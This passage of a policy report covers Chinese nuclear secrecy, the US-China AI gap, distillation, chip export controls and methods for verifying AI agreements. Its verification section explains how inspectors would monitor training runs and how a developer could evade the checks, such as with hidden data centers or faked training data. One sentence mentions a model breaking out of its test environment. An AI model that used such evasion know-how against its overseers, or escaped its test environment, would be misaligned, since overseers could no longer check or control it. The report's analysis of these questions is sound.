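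Both arguments favor showing weapons more than publishing data, because a parade can impress a rival and please a crowd without revealing any figures. When China paraded 52 new weapons systems in October 2009, the defense ministry called the parade an important step in transparency. Kardon saw that the military might go no further than parades because announcing a realistic test in advance would weaken deterrence if the test failed. Kardon expected China to become more open as its forces improved, but only selectively.

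Simon Hansen made a similar forecast in The Strategist (2014), an Australian policy journal, after China let the US defense secretary aboard its first aircraft carrier and admitted foreign reporters to the defense ministry's monthly press conferences. The same spring, American officials briefed Chinese military leaders on the Pentagon's developing cyber doctrine, but China gave no briefing in return.

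### Finished weapons

Chinese displays have since become much bigger. The parade in Beijing on September 3, 2025 included DF-61 land-based intercontinental missiles, according to Cook's *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump* (2026). Guo and Liang (2026) report in the Global Times article *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* that China also formally unveiled the JL-3, a submarine-launched missile, at the parade. China had deployed the JL-3 three years earlier. Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military expert quoted in the article, says this is the usual practice, and that when a platform appears in official releases, a newer generation is typically already in service.

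China's biennial air show opens in Zhuhai on December 7, 2026, with more than 3,000 pieces of equipment and a record of over 170 aircraft in the main exhibition area, according to China Military Online's *Sneak Peek at Cutting-edge Equipment at Airshow China* (2026). The show is meant to promote exports and to impress the public and foreign governments, according to Military Times' *The PLA super-sizes its weapons displays it at China's biennial air show* (2026). State television has already shown two stealth drones parked at the site. One of them appeared in the 2025 parade, but *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention* (Liang Rui, 2026) could still report only guesses about its name and purpose.

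### Two missiles into the Pacific

On September 25, 2024, China fired an intercontinental missile from Hainan into the South Pacific, its first long-range launch over international waters in more than 40 years. It warned the United States, Britain, France, Australia and New Zealand. Government papers reported in the Taipei Times (2025) show that Australia got its warning the evening before, with few details, and that Pacific island countries got none.

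Sources disagree about whether China notified Japan of its 2024 ICBM test. Rodgers, Lin and Li (*China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification*, 2026) list Japan among the countries that China told. But Japan's government spokesman said on the day of the launch that there had been no notice (AFP, *Japan not notified of ICBM test by China*, 2024), and Kristensen and colleagues, citing the Pentagon, also say that China did not notify Japan.

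On July 6, 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile about 7,300 kilometers from the South China Sea into the South Pacific. According to Asia Society's *PLA Watch 25*, China warned the United States, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Papua New Guinea and Taiwan. Australia got about 23 hours' notice, but the United States and Japan got only a few hours. The US State Department said the notice also lacked key details, according to Frontado's *US says China gave only hours' warning before Pacific submarine missile launch* (2026). The Chinese navy's statement, in Xinhua's *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026), did not name the missile and gave its destination only as "relevant high seas" in the Pacific.

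In August the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of such tests, including the launch area, the direction and the general class of missile. Giving this notice may have a small downside for China, because American tracking ships and planes would have more time to get into position and measure the missile's flight, though Rodgers and colleagues see none. But China's 2009 launch notification agreement with Russia, another much stronger nuclear power, already has a 24-hour standard (Liang 2026, *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*), so weakness alone can't explain the short notice to Washington.

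### The 2025 white paper

In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office published the country's first white paper on arms control in 20 years. It says nuclear transparency should be voluntary, suit each country's conditions and take account of its security. It adds that transparency about "intentions and policies" has the most practical value in the present situation, and that China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first is the most practical measure. Lu and Teng made much the same argument in 2012, when China had well under half as many warheads as in 2025.

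The paper reports that China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, more than any other country, and that 508 of them were at civilian industrial sites. It also notes that China has sent the UN yearly reports on its military spending since 2007. China clearly accepts some kinds of inspection. The chemical treaty applies the same rules to all its members, and inspecting a chemical plant does not reveal where missiles are.

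The paper gives no warhead total or planned size for China's nuclear forces. It calls them "lean and effective" and says China keeps them at the minimum level national security requires. Kristensen and colleagues point out that China has never defined that minimum and has barely acknowledged its new silo fields. Chinese officials call the Pentagon's estimates exaggerated but offer no figure of their own. The paper also claims that China has the most predictable nuclear policy of any nuclear-weapon state, but foreign planners could not have predicted from that policy that the arsenal would triple.

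Robert Rust of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that more openness would not necessarily have been a good sign, because secrecy goes with China's defensive posture and giving it up could mean that the posture was changing. This is a reasonable argument about where weapons are hidden, but a weaker one about how many there are, since Britain and France published their totals for years while relying on hidden submarines to survive an attack.

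Chinese diplomats have since kept to the white paper's position. In its April 2026 report on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that China practices "maximum nuclear transparency without compromising national security". Any amount of disclosure could meet that standard, because China decides what would compromise its security. According to China Daily, the same report called for voluntary discussions of nuclear transparency, which is a small sign of openness.

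### What China shows and what it withholds

China has become less open in one respect. Kristensen and colleagues write that it has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017. It is now building reactors and reprocessing plants that it calls civilian but that could supply material for weapons.

| Subject | What China discloses | Would more detail help an attacker aim? |
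|---|---|---|
| New weapons | Displays at parades and air shows, often after the weapons enter service | Rarely |
| Missile tests into the Pacific | Notice to selected countries, usually less than a day ahead | No |
| Chemical industry | International inspections | No |
| Separated plutonium | Reports until 2017, none since | No |
| Warhead total and planned size | Nothing | Only if the attacker had found nearly every launcher |
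| Which silos are loaded, where mobile launchers hide | Nothing | Yes |

As the argument predicts, China has become more open about its finished weapons as it has grown stronger, but it has not become more open about numbers, locations or plans. Fear of attack is an especially poor explanation for its missing plutonium reports, since they would mainly help other governments forecast how many warheads China could build.

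### Why the numbers stay closed

China may still see itself as weaker than the United States in nuclear forces. Hui Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese-language sources to argue that China's leaders have always sized their nuclear force against their main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building once it could strike back at Soviet cities. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as the main adversary, and the old force had almost no capacity to retaliate against it. Zhang thinks the main reasons for the buildup are American missile defenses and weapons that can destroy missiles on the ground. Chinese officials say something similar in public. In October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, who now heads the foreign ministry's arms control department, accused Washington of seeking "absolute strategic advantages" and cited the planned Golden Dome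 missile shield, according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026).

On this reading, China should become more open once it trusts its ability to retaliate. That trust might come from regular submarine patrols with missiles that can reach the United States, or from limits on American defenses. Mastro's study also treats a rising power's refusal as something that can change with conditions. The warhead total would be a natural first disclosure, since publishing it would put few missiles at risk. If American defenses keep growing, continued Chinese secrecy would also fit this reading.

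The 1980s fit this argument poorly, though. According to Zhang, China's leaders were satisfied with their nuclear force then, yet they did not publish its total size. They did let American weapons scientists tour their nuclear sites when the United States was close to being an ally. Like the launch agreement with Russia, those tours suggest that China's openness depends on its relations with the country asking, perhaps more than on its strength.

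Secrecy may also serve purposes that have little to do with survival. In early 2024 American intelligence reports said corruption had left some of China's new silos with lids that did not work properly. That spring Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos in satellite images and concluded that crews were probably repairing or replacing the lids. Officers responsible for such defects would want to keep visitors out however strong China became, much as Soviet officers wanted to hide waste. Short launch notices also make it less embarrassing for a navy to cancel a launch, because few people have been told about it. China appears to have planned a second launch on July 6, 2026 and canceled it.

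If such motives dominate, China will keep withholding harmless information even after its retaliatory force is secure. For example, it would stay silent about plutonium while showing more weapons at each parade. If China resumed its plutonium reports soon, that would be good evidence against this interpretation, because the reports would earn it some trust without making any missile easier to find.

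Another possibility is that China keeps changing what counts as "strong enough." In 1982 China's terms were that the superpowers halve their arsenals, and Moscow has since cut its own by far more. But by 2020 Fu Cong was asking the United States to come down to China's level. In October 2026 Li Chijiang, China's disarmament ambassador, called for "drastic and substantive reductions" by the state with the largest arsenal, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). Li apparently meant the United States, though Russia has more warheads.

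But both countries still improve their nuclear weapons, which the 1982 terms also ruled out. American missile defenses have grown since then, so China could need more warheads to be as sure it could retaliate. As long as American forces keep changing, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether China is applying its standard honestly or stretching it.

China could settle the matter by naming in advance the threshold at which it would publish its numbers or join talks on limits. If Washington met that threshold and Beijing followed through, the critics would be wrong. If Beijing asked for something else instead, it would be hard to rebut the suspicion that it keeps moving the standard. The closest thing to a threshold so far is the cut of 2,000 American weapons that Trump says China wants, but that figure is secondhand.

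An easier test may come sooner, in the dialogue on nuclear risks that the three leaders promised in Shenzhen. The talks could cover advance notice of launches, and China could offer Washington the 24 hours it already promises Moscow. Fear for the survival of its missiles would not easily explain a refusal.

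## What would AI verification reveal, and which side would gain more from it?

China is behind the United States in artificial intelligence, as it is in nuclear warheads, but its AI companies trail by only months. They also publish many of their best models, while American companies keep most of theirs closed. The two countries would therefore lose different things by opening up to verification.

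### How far behind is China?

Every leading model since 2023 has been American, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from the results of many tests. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4, the best Chinese model it had tested by then, was about eight months behind. In July CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as a model that OpenAI had released the previous December.

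Other measures make the gap look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. But a few percent can represent months of work, and many tests no longer distinguish well between the best models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found the gap almost closed but also warned that progress was outpacing the tests.

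The size of the gap also depends on the task. Kimi K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a public ranking of text answers when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in July 2026, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But in hacking tests by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, the leading American models produced a fully working attack in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

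All these comparisons use models that outsiders can try. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, and outsiders can't measure how far ahead those are. Suppose a Chinese model matches the best public American model of seven months ago, and an American company has been using a better one internally for three months. The real gap would then be about ten months. If American companies held their best models back for longer, the public gap could shrink while the real one grew.

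The United States also has more compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. American restrictions keep the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Chinese officials agree that the United States is ahead in compute. In September 2026 China's commerce ministry accused Washington of pursuing a "computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, quote Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, who calls the gap between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile". By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thought tighter chip controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

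### What could each side do with the other's secrets?

| What a country discloses | What the other side can do with it | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | Count them, sanction their owners, attack them | Mostly the United States |
| Model weights, training methods and data | Copy them | Mostly China |
| Test results and incident reports | Guard against the same danger, judge the rival's progress | Both, though China learns more about unreleased models |

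Chips and data centers are the closest match to missile silos. A large data center stays in one place, and satellites can often find it. Declaring it would add details that a photograph can't show, such as which chips are inside. The United States controls the supply of the best chips and could use those details in its export controls, while China has no similar hold over American data centers. An attacker could also use the declared sites as a target list. As with the 20 launchers, a country with fewer data centers would suffer more from losing each one. But an AI model would survive an attack if its owner had kept a copy elsewhere.

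Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, differ from missile locations because whoever copies them has the model. If American inspectors learned where China's missiles were, the United States could destroy them but wouldn't gain any missiles. Now suppose Chinese and American inspectors each secretly copied the other side's best AI model. China would gain about seven months, while the United States would get something roughly as good as what it had built seven months earlier. Nearly all the benefit would go to China, even though both sides had equal inspection rights. For AI, the risk of exposing secrets is therefore a reason for the stronger side to resist inspections.

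The leader could still learn from the follower's training methods. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts say Chinese companies take a leaner approach because American ones have more chips. If a Chinese method halved the compute needed for a given result, a company with 100 units of compute could do the work of 200, while a company with 20 could do the work of 40. The ratio between them would stay at five to one, but the larger company would gain 100 units of capacity and the smaller one 20.

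The United States can already learn much of this without inspectors, because Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 without needing Beijing's cooperation. China therefore has fewer secrets left that others could copy, and a deal that opened each side's weights to the other would hurt American companies much more than Chinese ones.

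Test results help both sides when the danger is shared. If one country finds that a model can break into company networks by itself, the other can test its own models and repair its networks. But results also show how strong a model is, and American results for unreleased models would surprise Beijing more than Chinese results for public models would surprise Washington. Reporting that a model broke out of its test environment warns the other side, but sharing the full record of how it did so could teach others to do the same.

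### Distillation

Copying can help a follower in AI through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes this case and draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use, and that Beijing encouraged it as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers.

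On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went much further. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It accused them of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used networks of resellers to get around American restrictions on users in China. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work.

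The advisory's list of models that DeepSeek copied can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But those two American models came out in August and September 2025, and the agencies themselves say DeepSeek released R1 early that year. The list may include models copied to train later versions of V3.

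China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It didn't deny that Chinese companies use distillation, but called it a common and neutral technique and pointed out that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she hadn't read the reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

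It is harder to say how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Leading models usually train on trillions of tokens, so billions of copied tokens are a small share of their training data. But a carefully chosen example of difficult reasoning can teach a model much more than an average page of text. Reuters also notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

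The test results fit a middle view. A company that trained on another model's answers would do best on the kinds of questions it had asked, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than in general rankings. But a shortage of compute could produce the same pattern, and either cause could also explain the seven-month average delay.

Distillation may explain only part of the progress, but it relied on answers that paying customers can get. The weights would give a rival the whole model at once, including abilities the rival had not thought to ask about.

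### The American case for secrecy

American officials now argue for secrecy as Chinese officers used to, but the danger they cite is copying rather than attack. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn that the extraction of "proprietary functionalities" threatens American technological leadership. They advise companies to watch for suspicious accounts and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, limit how their models' output can be used to build competing systems. A government that considers paid access this risky would object much more strongly to foreign inspectors inside a laboratory.

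Some Americans also fear what China would do with a lead. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes a September essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". Amodei called for a slowdown in the same essay, so the fear isn't limited to people who want to race.

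The United States has resisted inspection for this reason before. It dropped its own proposal for "anytime anywhere" missile inspections before signing the INF Treaty in 1987, and the Cox Report of 1999 said laboratory exchanges had helped China find scientists who knew warhead secrets. In both cases, U.S. officials worried that visitors would learn how to build something, and AI laboratories have far more of that kind of information than a missile garrison does.

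### Checking without copying

An inspector often needs only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a company trained a model above an agreed size. Several methods could give that answer while keeping the model secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that monitor the links between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Each layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance by itself, so using several would give a margin of safety. The six layers cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

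Verification would start with counting chips. Each government would declare the large clusters on its territory and their owners, and inspectors could visit to check that no chips had gone to undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues consider chip ownership much less sensitive than chip use, because a list of data centers contains no weights or algorithms. They admit that an adversary could use such a list to choose targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union still exchanged the locations of their nuclear bases. That comparison is less reassuring for China, because those two countries had arsenals large enough to survive disclosure.

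Next, inspectors would check whether the declared work accounts for what the chips could have done. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 chips runs for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days. If the company declares training and other work worth 850,000, inspectors would ask about the remaining 50,000. Sensors could estimate the true total from the electricity the chips used. If that estimate could be off by 10 percent, the company could hide 90,000 chip-days, equal to 1,000 chips working throughout, which would be enough for a fairly serious secret project.

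Devices on the network could detect more. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and recording this traffic could show whether it matches the declared work. But the traffic can contain the model itself, so the recording would have to go to a small computer cluster that both sides had inspected and that released only the result of the check.

The same sealed cluster could re-run samples of the training. The developer would save copies of the model at regular points and declare the data and code it used between them. Inspectors would pick some of these stretches at random, repeat them and compare the results with the saved copies. Suppose a training run has 1,000 stretches and the developer lied about 5 percent of them. Checking 60 would catch at least one lie about 95 percent of the time, using about 6 percent of the original computation. If the developer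 lied about only 1 percent, the chance would fall to roughly 45 percent. Repeating a stretch can also give slightly different numbers even when the developer is honest, and a dishonest developer might design data that passes the check while hiding what the training really did.

Cryptography could show that a verdict is genuine. With a chip feature called Confidential Computing, the developer supplies an encrypted model and the inspector supplies encrypted tests. The chip runs a program that both sides have approved, keeps the inputs secret and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. The inspector learns whether the model passed, for example, a test for helping users make biological weapons, and the developer never sees the questions. A zero-knowledge proof could show mathematically that a computation happened as declared, without revealing its contents or requiring either side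 to trust the chip. Producing one generally takes many times more computation than the original task, which is a serious obstacle for a training run that already occupies thousands of chips.

Limiting the output to verdicts protects a model's weights better than its training methods. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up 8 trillion bits, while an inspector who asked 10,000 yes-or-no questions would get at most 10,000 bits. But a valuable training method might fit in a paragraph. Inspectors who could choose their questions freely might learn it from far fewer answers, so both sides would have to approve the questions as well as the equipment.

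| Method | What inspectors would learn | What still needed work in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Number, place and owner | Finding hidden or scattered clusters |
| Power and other sensors | Roughly how much work the chips did | Sensors and good estimates of normal use |
| Network monitoring | Whether traffic matches the declaration | Suitable devices and ways to analyze the data |
| Re-running samples | Whether the declared training happened | Trusted clusters and tests for faked data |
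| Signed results from secure chips | Pass or fail on agreed tests | Chips that can resist a government's hackers |

Some parts of a verification system already exist. By 2025, Nvidia, Google, Huawei and the British company Graphcore had built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. The UK AI Security Institute used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety tests confidentially. Baker and colleagues nonetheless expected that determined governments could hack the existing versions, and could get around the technical layers of verification until research progressed substantially. Only the layers that rely on people were nearly ready.

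Cheaters would also look for the weakest check. If inspectors catch 90 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden data centers, a determined cheater will build a hidden data center, and the system will catch about 30 percent of cheating. Improving the tests on declared models would not raise that rate.

Even a working verification system could favor one side. A chip's maker normally decides which system software the chip will accept, so if the agreement relied on Nvidia's chips, Beijing would suspect a backdoor, and Washington would suspect one in Huawei's. Baker and colleagues suggest that the chipmaker could hand over this authority, and that any mechanism for shutting chips down should require approval from several parties. Whistleblower programs would probably favor China, because an American engineer who reported a violation would face less danger than a Chinese one.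 Cheating would be easier to discover in the United States, as Coe and Vaynman's point about open societies suggests.

### When does knowing a rival's position raise the risk?

Verification that revealed how strong each side's models were, but no weights or methods, could still change how much risk each side took. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build a powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum called μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the safety level it chose, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team that loses to a safe rival still gets part of the benefit, and enmity measures how much of the benefit it misses out on. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is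 as bad as a disaster.

When everyone's ability is public, the leader's safety level depends on how close the second team is. If the second team is 0.3 behind, it can win only by choosing a safety level at least 0.3 below the leader's. If enmity is 1, losing is worth nothing to the second team, so any chance of a safe win is worth taking. The leader therefore has to limit its own safety level to 0.3, because the second team could then catch up only with zero safety, which would gain it nothing. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

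The chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the formulas in the paper, shows how much information matters.

| Enmity | Maximum ability (μ) | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56% | 42% |

A higher μ means that ability matters more than cutting corners, which makes the race safer. Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether a risk is worth taking. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own ability or everyone's depends on enmity and on how much ability matters. If teams know only their own ability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If abilities are public, two strong teams will cut corners whenever they are close. But when enmity is lower and ability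 matters less, public knowledge can be safer, as in the last row.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model of two states, each side's chance of winning depends on the difference in their scores and on how "decisive" the race is:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × (A's score − B's score)))

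Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the decisiveness. If A leads by 0.1, it wins about 52 percent of the time when m is 1 and about 99 percent when m is 50. A side therefore gains little by cutting corners when m is 1 but a lot when m is 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of both sides' abilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is high, above about 6 in their main example. Openness can show two states that they are far apart in ability, which leads them to compete less, or that they are close, which leads them to compete harder. The first effect is stronger when luck matters a lot.

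Their historical cases illustrate both effects. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United States saw how close the race was, sped up its program and launched its own satellite four months later. The missile gap of the same years shows the harm of not knowing, since a mistaken fear of being far behind drove an American buildup. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing toward an atomic bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one. The authors chose these cases to fit the categories in their model, so the cases show how the effects could work but not how common they are.

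The contest between the United States and China looks close and fairly hostile, which makes openness about capabilities riskier in both models. It doesn't look very decisive yet, since American companies have led by several months without shutting Chinese ones out. If AI systems start to improve their successors quickly, a small lead could become permanent, and the same disclosures would be more dangerous. News that the secret American models were far ahead might discourage Beijing from a risky effort to catch up, while news that they were only slightly ahead might encourage one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related study of technology races, also concludes that a laggard that isn't very capable will hold back a risky technology until it catches up.

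Both models treat ability as fixed before the race begins, but distillation shows that a follower can learn from what it sees, and copying would shrink the gap. Under Armstrong and colleagues' rule with an enmity of 1, a leak that cut the gap from 0.3 to 0.1 would lower the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.1. Protecting American models, as Washington wishes to do, could therefore reduce the danger to China as well, provided that American companies actually used their lead to improve safety.

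Knowing whether a rival has kept an agreement is different from knowing how strong it is. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an economic model of competing AI companies, describes a case in which the shared risk of disaster is high compared with profits and each company would stop if and only if its rivals stopped. If the companies can't observe one another's decisions well, each keeps going in the hope that the others will give up first. They need to know whether the others have stopped, and a pass-or-fail check could show this without revealing anyone's weights or exact position in the race.

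## Would Chinese disclosures about AI chips help the United States enforce export controls?

Counting chips is probably the first step in verifying an AI agreement. It may be more sensitive for China than Baker and colleagues suggest, because the United States is trying to keep many of those chips away from Chinese companies. A list of missile bases might never be used to plan an attack, but American officials are already investigating chip smuggling and could use a list of chips immediately.

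### What enforcers know

The US export controls discussed here require licenses to sell advanced chips, or access to them, to Chinese users. Washington has tightened them in stages since October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that exporters also need a license for chips going to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips end up. The department had cast doubt on that requirement a year earlier, when it stopped enforcing a related set of rules. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had left the United States in between.

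Enforcers usually know who first bought a chip. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, has records of its sales to server makers and distributors, and license applications name a buyer. But enforcers often don't know where the chip is now, who uses it or who passed it on.

Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them, by renting time on servers abroad. The bureau's rule of November 19, 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a license, reviewed case by case, for advanced chips sent to any data center that supplies a lot of computing power to companies based in China. Data centers that already had such customers must obtain a license within 90 days to keep serving them, and operators must investigate who owns their customers. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand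 and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that chips will be passed on. American companies don't need these country-based licenses if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The threshold for a "large amount" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a US government measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works with. An H100, Nvidia's top chip of 2022, has a rating of nearly 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a big customer's chips across several buildings.

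Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). In early November it was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips in Europe. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) calls this a loophole in American law. The week Washington announced the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use chips in Indonesia, according to *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* (The Information). Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

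Washington acted on chip rentals without any Chinese disclosure. The Commerce Department can make data centers in Indonesia or Thailand identify their customers because they want to keep buying American chips. Until November, the main thing it lacked was clear legal authority. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls claims by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable". A Chinese declaration would add little, and if it covered only chips on Chinese territory, it would leave out those rented abroad.

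### Fifteen thousand unexplained chips

A declaration would matter more for chips inside China. Suppose Beijing declares 100,000 advanced chips. American sales records account for 60,000 of them, and analysts estimate that Chinese factories made 25,000, which leaves 15,000 unexplained.

Investigators could estimate the scale of smuggling from a national total of China's AI chips, but they would need a breakdown by site to know where to look.

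| Site | Declared | Known legal sales | Made in China | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| B | 30,000 | 20,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| C | 20,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| D | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 60,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 |

Site D has only a tenth of the chips but more than half of the unexplained ones, so investigators would start with its owner and suppliers. Serial numbers would help them most, because Nvidia could match each number to the first buyer. The matches might show that a few distributors sold most of the 15,000.

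The subtraction is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. If Chinese factories might have made between 15,000 and 35,000 chips, the unexplained number could be anywhere from 5,000 to 25,000. The estimates also have to account for legal chips that broke or were resold. Beijing could declare only 85,000 chips, which would make the gap disappear. An unverified declaration is therefore most useful to American enforcers if China is honest, and a government that knew about the smuggling would have a good reason to underreport.

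The gap between the chips China has and those it obtained legally could be large enough to show up even in rough totals. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that smugglers have already brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China, according to Stan's *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (2026). If that is right, an honest Chinese total would embarrass both governments.

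### What happened to DeepSeek

The best-known Chinese disclosure about AI hardware came from the company DeepSeek, which wrote in its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model that it had trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or a little under two months, which DeepSeek priced at $5.6 million. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 export controls, and the United States barred its sale to China in 2023.

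The report described no violation, but many Americans doubted that a company could get such good results with so few chips. After DeepSeek's R1 model became famous in January 2025, the Commerce Department looked into whether the company had used banned chips. That April, a US House committee on competition with China accused DeepSeek of using tens of thousands of restricted chips and asked Nvidia about its sales in Asia. In June, a State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

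The allegations have become more specific since then. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the chips.

DeepSeek's report drew attention to the company, but it isn't clear that the report helped anyone prove a violation. It listed chips that DeepSeek could have bought legally. The later allegations were about other chips, and American officials gave the public little evidence for those allegations. The model was good enough that people would probably have asked the same questions if DeepSeek had said nothing about its hardware, and they might have been more suspicious.

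There is little evidence that Chinese laboratories now publish less about their hardware, though they have an obvious motive to. DeepSeek disclosed more in September 2025, when it said in a Nature paper that turning V3 into R1 had taken 512 H800s and cost $294,000. It also acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, an older chip that Washington barred in 2022, and had used them in early experiments. A company can own A100s lawfully if it bought them before the ban. Companies may well keep publishing the details that make them look law-abiding and efficient, which would make their papers a poor guide to smuggling.

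### Accusing Moonshot without a declaration

American agencies evidently had their own sources on Moonshot's chips. Within days of the release of the company's Kimi K3 model in July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had bought servers with GB300 chips, part of the Blackwell line, and had used more of them in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened Chinese companies with sanctions over distillation, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026).

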